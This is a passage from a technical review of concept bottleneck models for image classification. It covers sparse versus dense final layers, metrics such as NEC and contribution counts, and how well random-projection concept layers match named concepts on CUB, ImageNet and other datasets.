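Srivastava and colleagues found that such entries made up 6,687 of the 28,950 entries (23.10%) in LF-CBM's top-five lists for CUB, and 162 (0.56%) of those in VLG-CBM's. They consider negative concepts less informative, and the first photograph shows why. Four of LF-CBM's five entries for it are negative: the bird is not brown and white, does not have white and black coloration, has no black bib with white stripes, and is not black and white. These four contribute 5.73 of the 7.10 listed. The only positive entry is "iridescent feathers", which would fit many species and contributes 1.37,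 or 12% of the whole sum.

A negative entry can still be faithful, because the model did use that term. The absence of a feature can also be good evidence when two species differ only in that feature. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, Oikarinen and colleagues' model relies mainly on "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" increases its confidence. The number of negative entries is better understood as a measure of how much a reader can learn about the bird from an explanation.

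The label "NOT" is also too strong, because a normalised score below zero means only that the score is below the training average, and the feature may still be present. In diagrams of the final layer's weights, Oikarinen and colleagues use the same word to mark a negative weight, regardless of the image.

A sparser final layer does not reliably remove these negative entries. When Srivastava and colleagues limited LF-CBM to an average of five weights per class, four of the five entries in the explanation for the first photograph were still negative, and their share of the listed contributions rose from 81% to 94%. But the explanation for the bird with the yellow head no longer had any negative entries. Dense layers can also avoid negative entries. LaBo's weights and printed contributions are all positive, yet its lists explain almost nothing.

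### The case for dense layers

Every weight in a dense layer is available, and the complete list of contributions adds up exactly to the class score. In this sense a dense model is as faithful as a sparse one, and only the shortened list is misleading. But LaBo's complete list for one bird has 10,000 entries, which Yan and colleagues thought too many to check. The toxicity models also show that a serious fault can go unnoticed in a dense layer that anyone could inspect.

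A stronger defence is that a model may actually decide by combining many weak cues. Wong and colleagues' results support this for some models. The dense sentence classifier was barely better than chance with only its five strongest features and performed almost as well without them, so its decisions come mostly from the many others and a short list would misdescribe it. Training a sparse layer replaces such a classifier with a different one, and the explanation then describes the replacement. That is fine if people use the sparse model for their predictions, but if they keep using the dense model, they need to check that both behave alike, as Wong and colleagues did with the word "christianity".

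Having many non-zero weights is weak evidence that many cues matter, however. Without an L1 penalty, nothing in training pushes the weight of a useless concept to exactly zero. A better test is how much accuracy the model loses when it has to manage with few weights. Oikarinen and colleagues trained LF-CBM both ways:

| Dataset | Sparse | Dense | Gain from density (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 87.50% | 1.10 |
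| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 67.93% | 2.80 |
| CUB | 74.31% | 74.25% | −0.06 |
| Places365 | 43.68% | 48.25% | 4.57 |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 74.09% | 2.14 |

On ImageNet, the sparse model has 34,550 non-zero weights out of about 4.5 million, less than 1%, and is about two points less accurate than the dense model. On CUB it loses no accuracy, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to overfitting in the dense model. Most of the weights in these dense layers therefore add little to accuracy. The dense layer helps most on Places365, where it is nearly five points more accurate. Whether that gain is worth an unreadable explanation depends on what the model is used for.

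Oikarinen and colleagues found that people rated the explanations from dense layers about as reasonable as those from sparse layers, but the raters saw only the names of the top five concepts, not their contributions. Dense and sparse models often have similar top concepts, so the raters could not tell that these concepts accounted for a few percent of the dense model's decision and more than half of the sparse model's.

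### Wrong concepts in a short list

Making the final layer sparse changes W_F but not the concept layer W_c. If the score for "orange legs" is wrong, it is equally wrong whether the explanation uses five concepts or 10,000.

Srivastava and colleagues show this by limiting the other models to an average of five weights per class and explaining the same three photographs again. In most cases the unlisted contributions shrink to zero or nearly zero, but many of the listed concepts are still poor reasons. For the third photograph, three of LaBo's concepts include details a photograph cannot show. The largest contribution, 1.10, now comes from the bird not being "sometimes called the 'sea sparrow' due to its black and white plumage". Another 0.37 comes from a yellow head that "is thought to be a sign of maturity and wisdom", and 0.15 from a series of high, thin peeps.

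LM4CV keeps its dense layer, so it can have five weights per class only if all 200 species share five concepts. Its explanations are then complete, but every bird gets the same list, including "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species", which makes sense only for a pelican. The same training could make a random projection's explanations just as short and complete, even though its concepts would be meaningless.

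## Counting the concepts used for each class

The limit of five weights per class is a setting of the number of effective concepts (NEC), which Srivastava and colleagues proposed because earlier papers had no common measure of how sparse a final layer was. With C classes and k concepts, it is

NEC(W_F) = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1[(W_F)_ij ≠ 0]

where i runs over the classes and j over the concepts. The bracket is 1 if the weight is non-zero and 0 otherwise, so NEC is the total number of non-zero weights divided by the number of classes. LF-CBM's usual ImageNet model has 34,550 non-zero weights for 1,000 classes, which gives an NEC of about 35. LaBo's dense layer on CUB has an NEC of 10,000.

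Here is a final layer small enough to count by hand, with three made-up bird species and six concepts:

| | orange legs | black wings | yellow head | white breast | forked tail | short beak | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Species C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The NEC is (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3. No species has three weights, and species C uses every concept in the model. A layer with three weights for each species would have the same NEC.

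### Accuracy at a fixed NEC

A model can usually gain accuracy by using more concepts, so Srivastava and colleagues compare models at the same NEC. ANEC-5 is the accuracy at NEC 5, which they chose so that a person could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. ANEC-avg is the average accuracy across NEC 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

For LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, GLM-SAGA trains 50 final layers, with λ falling from λ_max to λ_max/500. The layer whose NEC is closest to the target is selected, and its smallest weights are set to zero until its NEC equals the target. On CUB, an NEC of 5 means 1,000 non-zero weights for 200 species. If the closest layer had 1,040 non-zero weights, the 40 smallest would be set to zero, whichever species they belonged to.

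Srivastava and colleagues set the number of phrases to the target NEC for LM4CV, which keeps its dense layer. LaBo had no way to set its NEC, so they trained a sparse final layer on its concept scores. The LaBo scores below are therefore for this modified model, not the published one.

All four models in this comparison use CLIP-RN50, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image encoder, as their backbone:

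| Dataset | Measure | VLG-CBM | LF-CBM | LaBo | LM4CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ANEC-5 | 88.55% | 84.05% | 78.69% | 53.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | ANEC-avg | 88.63% | 85.43% | 82.05% | 69.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ANEC-5 | 65.73% | 56.52% | 44.82% | 14.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | ANEC-avg | 66.48% | 62.24% | 55.18% | 36.70% |
| ImageNet | ANEC-5 | 59.74% | 52.88% | 24.27% | 3.77% |
| ImageNet | ANEC-avg | 62.70% | 62.24% | 45.53% | 26.65% |
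| CUB | ANEC-5 | 60.38% | 31.35% | 41.97% | 3.63% |
| CUB | ANEC-avg | 66.03% | 52.70% | 59.27% | 15.25% |

VLG-CBM has the highest score in every row, and LM4CV scores below a bottleneck with random weights. LaBo does worse than LF-CBM on three datasets but better on CUB.

The size of VLG-CBM's lead depends heavily on the NEC. ANEC-avg includes the accuracy at NEC 5, so the average over the other five levels is (6 × ANEC-avg − ANEC-5) / 5. On ImageNet this gives 63.3% for VLG-CBM and 64.1% for LF-CBM. If the printed figures are right, LF-CBM was slightly ahead on average once both models had 10 or more weights per class. They may be wrong, because the paper gives the same ANEC-avg, 62.24%, for LF-CBM on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Srivastava and colleagues report no error bars, because repeating the experiments would have taken too many resources,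 so a difference of less than a point means little.

The same dependence appears with other backbones. On CUB with ResNet-18, VLG-CBM has an ANEC-5 of 75.79% and LF-CBM 53.51%, a gap of 22 points. But in its original paper, with 25 to 35 weights per class, LF-CBM scored 74.31%, within two points of VLG-CBM. On ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, the gap is 13 points at NEC 5 (73.15% against 60.30%) and 6 points in ANEC-avg (73.98% against 67.92%). ANEC-5 is a good measure for someone who needs explanations of about five concepts, but it exaggerates the difference between the methods for someone who would accept thirty.

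### Sizes of weights and differences between classes

A weight of 0.001 adds as much to the NEC as a weight of 5. For example, all five concepts in VLG-CBM's explanation for the bobolink count equally, although "black v on the back" and "black and white striped head" supply 94% of the summed contributions and the fifth concept on the list supplies 0.01 out of 6.62.

NEC is an average, so it also doesn't show how evenly the weights are spread across classes. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the number of weights per class for VLG-CBM at NEC 5, on CUB and Places365. Most classes had about five, and a few had more. If a paper reports only the NEC, its model could be like the toy one, so it would help to also report the largest number of weights in any class.

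*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* raises a different objection, that the same NEC is a much tighter restriction when there are few classes. With C classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 5 × C concepts in the whole model, because each class can bring in only five on average. ImageNet could have up to 5,000 concepts, but CIFAR-10 could have only 50 and a two-class medical task only 10.

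A model with many classes can have a very large vocabulary even though each class uses little of it. *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (2024), which explains vision networks through concepts, distinguishes "sparsity", the share of near-zero entries in one image's explanation, from "parsimony", having no more concepts in the whole dataset than necessary. At NEC 5, LM4CV has a vocabulary of five phrases and uses all of them for every class, while VLG-CBM uses a few concepts per class from a vocabulary of hundreds or thousands. Reading one explanation takes about the same amount of work with either model, but checking that every concept name is correct takes far more work with VLG-CBM.

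### The weights of rival classes

NEC counts each class's weights separately, but a prediction depends on the margin over rival classes. If s_i is the score of concept i, the margin between classes a and b is

Σ_i s_i × (W_ai − W_bi) + (b_a − b_b)

where W_ai is the weight of concept i for class a, and b_a is that class's constant. A concept affects the margin if it has different weights for the two classes, even if its weight for the winner is zero. With five weights in each row, up to ten concepts can decide between two classes.

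Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, print enough numbers for one ImageNet photograph to show the effect. Their model, called UCBM, doesn't get its concepts from a language model. It finds recurring patterns in the backbone's own embeddings, and a person then names them by looking at the images that match best. The photograph shows an electric ray, but the model predicted "stingray", by 1.97 to 1.65. These are the main contributions to both classes:

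| Concept | Stingray | Electric ray | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue/green dots | 1.77 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| blue dotted ray skin | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| dotted ray skin | −0.93 | 0.62 | −1.56 |
| everything else | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

An explanation of "stingray" alone would give "blue dotted ray skin" a contribution of 1.67. But the same concept also raised the score for "electric ray" by 0.89, so more than half of that contribution made no difference to the choice between the two classes. The concept that separated them most was "dotted ray skin", and it favoured the class with the lower score, which a count of the stingray weights would not show.

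### Counting the concepts active in one image

The weights in W_F are the same for every photograph, so NEC cannot vary from one image to the next. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* criticises L1 penalties for switching a concept off for a whole class or the whole dataset rather than for individual images. The relevant concepts may differ between a photograph where a bird's legs are visible and one where they are hidden.

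Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, the journal version of the 2024 preprint, propose counting the concepts that are active for each image. A concept is active if its score for the image is not zero and it has a non-zero weight for at least one class, whether or not that class wins. They report these averages, in which "selection" is a mechanism explained below:

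| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 4,238 of 4,521 | 212 of 212 | 1,820 of 2,008 |
| VLG-CBM at NEC 5 | 3,019 of 4,300 | 662 of 671 | 1,383 of 2,186 |
| UCBM without selection | 3,000 of 3,000 | 200 of 200 | 1,825 of 1,825 |
| UCBM with selection | 42 of 3,000 | 64 of 200 | 162 of 1,825 |

VLG-CBM has five non-zero weights per class on ImageNet, but about 3,000 concepts affect some class score for a typical photograph. This is possible because the 1,000 classes have 5,000 non-zero weights in total, enough for thousands of different concepts to have at least one. Concept scores in such models are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept with a weight counts as active.

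This count is best read as an upper limit. For a photograph of a poodle, a concept counts as active if it slightly changes the score for "fire engine", even though that class had no chance of being predicted. Most of the 3,019 concepts probably have no effect on which class scores highest.

On CUB at NEC 5, VLG-CBM has about 1,000 non-zero weights spread over at least 662 concepts, or roughly 1.5 per concept. At least 324 of those concepts must have a weight for only one species, since otherwise the total would exceed 1,000.

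Grounding DINO searches each photograph only for the concepts listed for its class. If just one species has "black v on the back" on its list, the concept layer gets positive examples from that species alone and could learn to recognise the species instead of the v. In the extreme case, a model with 200 concepts that each detect one species, rather than the feature they name, would have an NEC of 1 and could be highly accurate. Srivastava and colleagues present a small NEC as a way to control information leakage, but it limits how many scores a class can combine, not what information a single score can carry.

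### Models that choose concepts for each image

*Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* describes a model that uses a different set of concepts for each photograph. Its scores s are CLIP similarities, and every concept has a switch z that is 1 or 0. The class scores are the weights times z × s, so a concept that is switched off contributes nothing to any class. A linear function of the image embedding, passed through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1, gives the probability that a switch is on. Training learns this linear function together with the final layer. A penalty pulls the probabilities towards 0.0001, so a concept stays on only if it helps the classification enough to outweigh the penalty.

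With CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, the model kept an average of about 2 of 128 concepts (1.69%) on CIFAR-10, 28 of 211 (13.4%) on CUB and 314 of 4,505 (6.96%) on ImageNet. As the ImageNet result shows, a small percentage of a large vocabulary can still be far more concepts than a person would read.

Switching concepts off often raised accuracy. On CUB with CLIP-RN50, the model scored 64.70% with all its concepts and 72.26% with only 21.3% of them. Part of the gain may come from the pattern of which concepts are on, which can indicate the species even though removing scores adds no information. The switches are computed from the embedding using their own weights, which are trained on the class labels. Less overfitting could also explain part of the gain. Until someone separates the two effects, fewer active concepts are not evidence of less leakage in this model.

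Schrodi and colleagues select concepts by their scores. In the 2024 version, each concept has a learned threshold o, and its score s becomes max(0, s − o), so every score below the threshold becomes zero. A penalty on the remaining scores keeps their number small. On ImageNet, this left an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts (0.7%), with an accuracy of 79.03%, compared with 79.60% without the selection.

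The 0.7% figure is the most favourable. The same model used 80.8 of 200 concepts on CUB, about 40%. In the 2025 version, the preferred method subtracts the threshold, then keeps only the k highest scores, with k set separately for each dataset. On ImageNet, it uses 42 concepts (1.4%) and reaches 79.32% accuracy, compared with 78.78% for VLG-CBM at NEC 5. VLG-CBM is about half a percentage point more accurate on both CUB and Places365.

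Schrodi and colleagues also tried the 2023 model's on-off switches in their own model. The switches left 1,996 of 3,000 concepts active on ImageNet and all 200 on CUB, far more than the 2023 paper reported for its model. The two studies used different concepts and backbones, so the type of switch alone does not determine how sparse the result is.

None of these counts depends on whether the active concepts are in the picture. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured this on CUB, where human labels exist for all 312 attributes. They used the same kind of on-off switch with two sources of concept scores: CLIP similarities, and a detector trained on the human labels. With a ViT-L/14 backbone, the results were:

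| Source of scores | Active concepts per image | Active concepts that are correct | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarities | about 14 | 18.2% | 76.4% |
| Trained detector | about 11 | 53.8% | 77.5% |

The two models have similar accuracy and similarly short concept lists, but most of the concepts in the CLIP-based model's lists are wrong. Panousis and Marcos therefore define Clarity as the harmonic mean of class accuracy, sparsity and the share of correct concepts. A harmonic mean is low whenever one of its parts is low, so the CLIP-based model has a Clarity of only 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the other model.

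Clarity is not very sensitive to the number of active concepts, however, because it measures sparsity as the share of concepts that are inactive. With 312 concepts, a model with 5 active concepts has a sparsity of 0.984 and a model with 30 has 0.904. If half of the active concepts are correct and class accuracy is 75% in both cases, Clarity falls only from 0.69 to 0.68, although the reader has six times as many concepts to check.

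### Counting by contribution

Another way to count is to ask how many concepts it takes to account for most of a class score. Schrodi and colleagues sort the contributions to the predicted class by absolute value. They then find the smallest number of concepts that together reach 95% of the total:

smallest |S| such that Σ_(i in S) |s_i W_yi| ≥ 0.95 × Σ_(all i) |s_i W_yi|

Here y is the predicted class and S is a set of concepts. Because the formula uses absolute values, large positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. The averages for UCBM are:

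| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBM without selection | 8.79 | 5.79 | 46.1 |
| UCBM keeping the k highest scores | 4.95 | 5.25 | 24.72 |

Without selection, all 3,000 concepts are active on ImageNet, but about nine of them account for 95% of the predicted class's contributions. On CUB, selection reduces the active concepts from 200 to 64 but hardly changes the length of the explanation. The number of concepts needed also varies widely between classes. "Goldfish" and "harp" typically need one, while "golden retriever" and "monastery" need many more.

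*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses the same idea to define a standard for comparing models, the number of contributing concepts (NCC). With the coverage level τ set to 0.95, for example, an NCC of 5 means that five concepts explain at least 95% of a decision on average. As with NEC, researchers train final layers with different penalties and compare accuracies at equal NCC. The measure puts no fixed limit on the vocabulary, so a two-class model can use many concepts as long as it needs only a few for each image.

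The choice of τ is arbitrary, and a slightly different value can change the count. *SCoCCA* (2026), a method that breaks image embeddings down into concepts, avoids such a cutoff with the Hoyer index. For a list w of k numbers, the index is

(√k − ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂) / (√k − 1)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. It is 0 when all the numbers are equal and 1 when only one of them is non-zero. *SCoCCA* applies it to the amount of each concept in an image, but it works equally well for contributions. Its weakness is that a reader cannot translate an index of 0.8 into a number of concepts to check.

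### Where the counts disagree

The toy model shows how far apart these measures can be. Suppose it receives two photographs with the following concept scores, and that the constants are zero:

| | orange legs | black wings | yellow head | white breast | forked tail | short beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Photograph of C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

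For the photograph of A, the class scores are 4.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 3.15 for C, so A wins. For the photograph of C, they are 1.0, 1.0 and 5.2, so C wins. The counts are:

| Measure | Photograph of A | Photograph of C |
|---|---|---|
| NEC of the model | 3 | 3 |
| Non-zero weights of the predicted class | 1 | 6 |
| Concepts needed for 95% of the contributions | 1 | 2 |
| Hoyer index of the contributions | 1.00 | 0.82 |
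| Active concepts | 6 | 6 |
| Active concepts if only the two highest scores remain | 2 | 2 |

Species C has six weights, but forked tail and short beak supply 5.0 of its 5.2 points, so two concepts are enough to explain the prediction. All six concepts are active in both photographs because each has a weight for species C. Keeping only the two highest scores does not change either prediction.

The explanation for the photograph of A is "orange legs", with a contribution of 4.0. By the count of contributions, this explanation is complete, because "orange legs" supplies 100% of A's score. But if the score for "forked tail" rose from 1.0 to 1.5, C's score would rise to 4.15 and the prediction would change to C, while A's score and explanation would stay the same. Of the measures in the table, only the counts of active concepts include "forked tail" for this photograph, and they don't show that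 it could change the prediction.

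## How well random projections classify, and why

A model can use very few concepts per class even if its concepts mean nothing. To find out how accurate such a model can be, researchers fill the concept layer W_c with random numbers and train only the final layer. This random projection still gives every image k scores, but names like "orange legs" and "forked tail" would have nothing to do with them. Such bottlenecks can come close to the accuracy of ones with carefully chosen concepts, and on CUB one beat LF-CBM by 15 points.

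### Two linear layers are one linear layer

When both layers are linear, the class scores are W_F W_c z + b. The product W_F W_c is a matrix with one row per class and one column per entry of the embedding z. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the embedding, computes W z + b with a matrix W of the same shape. The bottleneck can therefore match the linear probe whenever some W_F makes W_F W_c equal to W.

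Suppose the embedding has only two entries, z₁ and z₂, and the linear probe gives a class the score 3z₁ + z₂. The concept layer contains two meaningless concepts:

- s₁ = z₁ + z₂
- s₂ = z₁ − z₂

A final layer with weights 2 and 1 computes 2s₁ + s₂ = 3z₁ + z₂, which is the probe's score. Other weights would match the probe's score for any other class, because s₁ and s₂ together determine z₁ and z₂. With s₁ alone, the final layer could only produce multiples of z₁ + z₂. The nearest to the probe's score is 2z₁ + 2z₂, which is off by z₁ − z₂.

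The same reasoning works for an embedding z with d entries. If W_c has at least d random rows, then with probability 1 the concept scores determine the embedding. The pseudoinverse of W_c, written W_c⁺, recovers it, because W_c⁺ W_c z = z for every z. Setting W_F = W W_c⁺ gives W_F W_c z = W z, so the bottleneck makes the same predictions as the linear probe.

With fewer than d rows, a random layer usually cannot match the probe exactly, but a trained layer can. For example, let W_c consist of the probe's rows, one per class, and let W_F give each class a weight of 1 on its own row and 0 on the others. This model is equivalent to the linear probe and has an NEC of 1, whatever concept names its rows are given. So even a model that easily beats a random projection may have false concept names.

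### A bound for fewer concepts than dimensions

Srivastava and colleagues worked out how well a random concept layer can imitate a linear probe when k is smaller than d. Their Theorem 4.1 makes three assumptions:

- The concept layer and the final layer are both linear.
- Every entry of W_c is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.
- The covariance matrix Σ of the embedding is positive definite, which means that the embedding varies at least a little in every direction.

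Take any linear function of the embedding, f(z) = w · z + b, such as the probe's score for one class. For a given W_c, let the final layer choose the weights w̃ and constant b̃ that bring f̃(z) = w̃ · W_c z + b̃ as close as possible to f(z). E(k) is the squared difference between the two, averaged over images and over random draws of W_c. The theorem gives these limits:

E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d

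E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance of the embedding in the direction where it varies most. The case k ≥ d follows from the pseudoinverse. The proof for k < d has five steps:

1. The average squared difference equals the variance of the difference plus the square of its mean. The right constant b̃ makes the mean zero, so only the variance remains.
2. Let e = w − W_cᵀ w̃ be the gap between the weights the final layer should reproduce and those it achieves. The variance of the difference is eᵀ Σ e, which is at most λ_max ‖e‖². Making e as short as possible is an ordinary least-squares problem.
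3. The vector W_cᵀ w̃ can be any weighted sum of the k rows of W_c, so it can be any point in the k-dimensional subspace that they span. The shortest possible e is the part of w perpendicular to that subspace.
4. A standard normal distribution favours no direction, so the subspace is equally likely to have any orientation. Rotate the space until the subspace lies along the first k coordinate axes. The rotation turns w into a vector v of the same length that points in a uniformly random direction. The final layer can match the first k coordinates of v and loses the other d − k.
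5. The squares of all d coordinates of v add up to ‖w‖². By symmetry, each square has the same expected value, ‖w‖²/d. The lost coordinates therefore have an expected total of (d − k)‖w‖²/d, or (1 − k/d)‖w‖². Multiplying by λ_max gives the bound.

(In the published proof, λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the square root of Σ, so it appears there as a square.)

CLIP-RN50 outputs embeddings with d = 1,024 entries. For this network the factor 1 − k/d is:

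| Random concepts (k) | 1 − k/d |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.75 |
| 512 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0 |

If the embedding varied equally in every direction, the bound would be the exact expected error, and 512 random concepts would reproduce half of the variance of each class score. The bound applies to a single class score. For a model with C classes, the errors add up, so the bound on the total error is C times as large if all class weight vectors have the same length.

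The bound can be very loose when the variance is uneven. Suppose the largest variance is 100, but a class score with ‖w‖ = 1 depends on a direction with a variance of 1. Ignoring the concepts and always predicting the average score would give an error of 1. The theorem's limit for 512 concepts is 50, so it provides no information in this case.

### Squared error and accuracy

The theorem limits only the squared error of the class scores, while accuracy depends on which score is highest. If the correct class leads by 5 to 1, errors of 1.5 in both scores cannot change the prediction. If it leads by 2.01 to 2.00, an error of 0.02 can. The final layer is trained to classify images, not to copy the probe, so it may do better than the closest copy. The theorem determines accuracy only when k is at least d, because the closest copy then has the same class scores as the probe and makes the same predictions.

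Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, give a result that bears more directly on accuracy. It applies only when some linear classifier can separate all the classes perfectly. In that case, the scores of random concepts still allow perfect separation with high probability, once the number of concepts is of order d. The result doesn't specify the multiple of d, so it can't be used to calculate exactly how many concepts a particular network needs.

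Wang and Paschke use this result to argue for a different kind of bottleneck, a decision tree in which every branching point has its own concepts. Each branching point would need about d random concepts, so a tree with four branching points would need about four times as many as an ordinary bottleneck. This makes it harder, but not impossible, for a tree to succeed with meaningless concepts.

### Embeddings that occupy little of their space

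Random projections may need far fewer than d concepts if the embeddings of real images occupy only a small part of the available space. Schmalwasser and colleagues develop this idea in two ways.

They begin with the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that a network's embeddings lie on or near a curved surface of m dimensions, with m much smaller than d. For example, a sheet of paper crumpled inside a box occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers can locate any point on the sheet.

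The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is a classic result about random projections of a finite set of points. If the projection has enough dimensions, it almost certainly preserves the distance between every pair of points up to a small relative error ε. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a later version of the lemma that covers a whole smooth surface. It guarantees this accuracy with probability 1 − p for a number of random concepts of order

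m × log(d V R / (τ ε)) × log(1/p) / ε²

where V is the volume of the surface, 1/τ limits how sharply it curves, and R describes how easily small patches can cover it. The required number grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with d, so a much larger embedding needs only slightly more random concepts if the surface stays equally simple. But the formula omits a constant factor, and it contains quantities that are hard to measure for a real network, so it cannot tell a researcher whether 300 random concepts are enough.

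If the concept scores preserve the distances between embeddings, different embeddings have different scores. A sufficiently flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, could then reconstruct the embedding from the scores and classify it. But the final layer of a CBM is usually linear, and a linear map generally cannot undo the curvature of a surface.

This is why the other argument, which replaces the curved surface with a flat one, is more relevant to ordinary CBMs. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that every embedding has the form z = U y, where y is a list of m hidden numbers and U is a fixed d × m matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. The concept scores are then W_c U y. If there are at least m random concepts, the pseudoinverse of W_c U recovers y with probability 1, and multiplying by U recovers the embedding. The final layer

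W_F = W U (W_c U)⁺

therefore reproduces the linear probe for every image, with m concepts instead of d.

Here is a case with d = 3 and m = 2. Let every embedding be (u, v, u + v), so that its third entry is always the sum of the other two. Two arbitrary concepts are enough to recover it:

- s₁ = first entry + third entry = 2u + v
- s₂ = second entry + third entry = u + 2v

Then u = (2s₁ − s₂)/3 and v = (2s₂ − s₁)/3, and the third entry is u + v. The factor 1 − k/d would be 1/3 here, but the actual error is zero.

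The construction also works if the concept layer applies a reversible function such as tanh to each score, but the final classifier then has to reverse that function first, so it is no longer linear. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 is not reversible, so the recovery argument does not apply to a bottleneck with on-off concepts.

Real embeddings are unlikely to lie exactly on a flat surface. But if most of their variation is in a few hundred directions, random projections should recover most of the information a linear probe uses long before k reaches d.

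### Accuracy as random concepts are added

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone. They drew the rows of W_c from a standard normal distribution, scaled each to length 1 and kept them fixed. They then trained a linear final layer with an elastic net penalty, and repeated the experiment with more and more random concepts.

Accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Random projections were only marginally less accurate than post-hoc CBMs, LF-CBMs and VLG-CBMs with the same number of concepts. Those models took their concepts from a language model, from ConceptNet or from Broden, a collection of images with concept labels. The results were the same on CUB, CIFAR-10 and Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes.

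To check the explanation, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the embedding from the random concept scores. Its error fell steadily as they added concepts, which confirms that the scores retain more of the embedding. This doesn't prove that the final layer reconstructs the embedding to classify, because it may need only the part that distinguishes the classes.

This comparison keeps the total number of concepts equal across models, but not the NEC. A final layer may use a hundred random concepts for a class where it would use twenty named ones, and a graph of accuracy against total concepts would not show the difference.

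### Random projections at a fixed NEC

Srivastava and colleagues included a random concept layer in their comparisons at a fixed NEC, and the gap is much wider there. The results below are for CLIP-RN50. The averages for NEC 10 to 30 are calculated from the published accuracy at NEC 5 and the published average over all six levels.

| Dataset | Number of random concepts | Guessing | Random projection, NEC 5 | Random projection, average for NEC 10–30 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
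|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 10% | 67.55% | 79.4% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 1% | 29.52% | 50.7% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet | 4,096 | 0.1% | 18.04% | 43.9% | 59.74% |
| CUB | 512 | 0.5% | 25.37% | 43.1% | 60.38% |

At NEC 5, VLG-CBM is 21 to 42 points more accurate than the random projection. On ImageNet, five meaningless concepts per class give 18% accuracy, which is about 180 times higher than guessing but not competitive. With 10 to 30 concepts per class, the random projection makes up much of the difference. On CIFAR-10, Srivastava and colleagues also found that the random projection came close to the best achievable accuracy once the NEC was large enough. As the NEC fell, the random projection and LF-CBM lost accuracy, while VLG-CBM lost almost none.

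They conclude that ANEC-5 is a good measure of how much meaning a concept layer has learned. The CLIP-RN50 results give this some support, but LF-CBM beats the random projection on CUB by only 6 points (31.35% against 25.37%), and the lead disappears with a different backbone.

### Birds and a backbone trained on birds

For the other CUB experiment, Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 that had already learned to classify the 200 species in CUB. With this backbone, the random projection had 512 concepts and did far better than LF-CBM at NEC 5:

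| Model | NEC 5 | Average for NEC 10–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection | 68.91% | 74.3% |
| LF-CBM | 53.51% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79% | 75.8% |

The ordinary network without a bottleneck scored 76.70%. The random projection reached about 90% of that accuracy with an average of five meaningless concepts per species. It was also more accurate than LF-CBM on average when both used 10 to 30 concepts per species. Meaningless concepts did not perform badly here, even at a low NEC.

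The likely reason is that the backbone had already been trained to classify species, which pushes photographs of the same species together in embedding space and different species apart. When the clusters are tight, almost any direction through the space gives each species its own typical score, and scores along a few directions can identify the species. CLIP-RN50 was never trained to tell these 200 species apart, so its clusters are probably looser.

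Other results fit this explanation. On ImageNet, the random projection scored 18.04% at NEC 5 with CLIP-RN50 and 41.49% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet itself. On Places365, it scored only 17.57% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's objects rather than on scenes, while VLG-CBM reached about 42%.

The two CUB backbones also differ in embedding size. ResNet-18's embeddings have 512 entries, so 512 random concepts are enough to recover them completely, while CLIP-RN50's have 1,024. This may account for part of the gap between 68.91% and 25.37%. It cannot explain the gap on ImageNet, where the random projection had 4,096 concepts, more than the number of entries in either backbone's embeddings.

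The result rules out using ANEC-5 with this backbone as evidence that concepts are meaningful, because the random projection scores higher than LF-CBM even though its concepts mean nothing. LF-CBM's concepts may still be meaningful, since a layer that detected leg colour and wing pattern might classify worse than one that had picked up arbitrary differences between species. The comparison also gives the random projection more than twice as many concepts as LF-CBM's usual set for CUB, which has 211.

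VLG-CBM's 7-point lead over the random projection is also hard to interpret. Class labels influence its concept labels, so some of the lead could come from information about the species rather than more accurate concepts.

Schmalwasser and colleagues describe their CUB backbone as a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Their finding that named concepts do only marginally better than random ones on CUB may therefore not depend on a backbone already trained to distinguish the species. But they did not fix the NEC, so their experiment does not show whether random concepts would do as well with only five per class.

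### Why a sparse final layer benefits from a wider random layer

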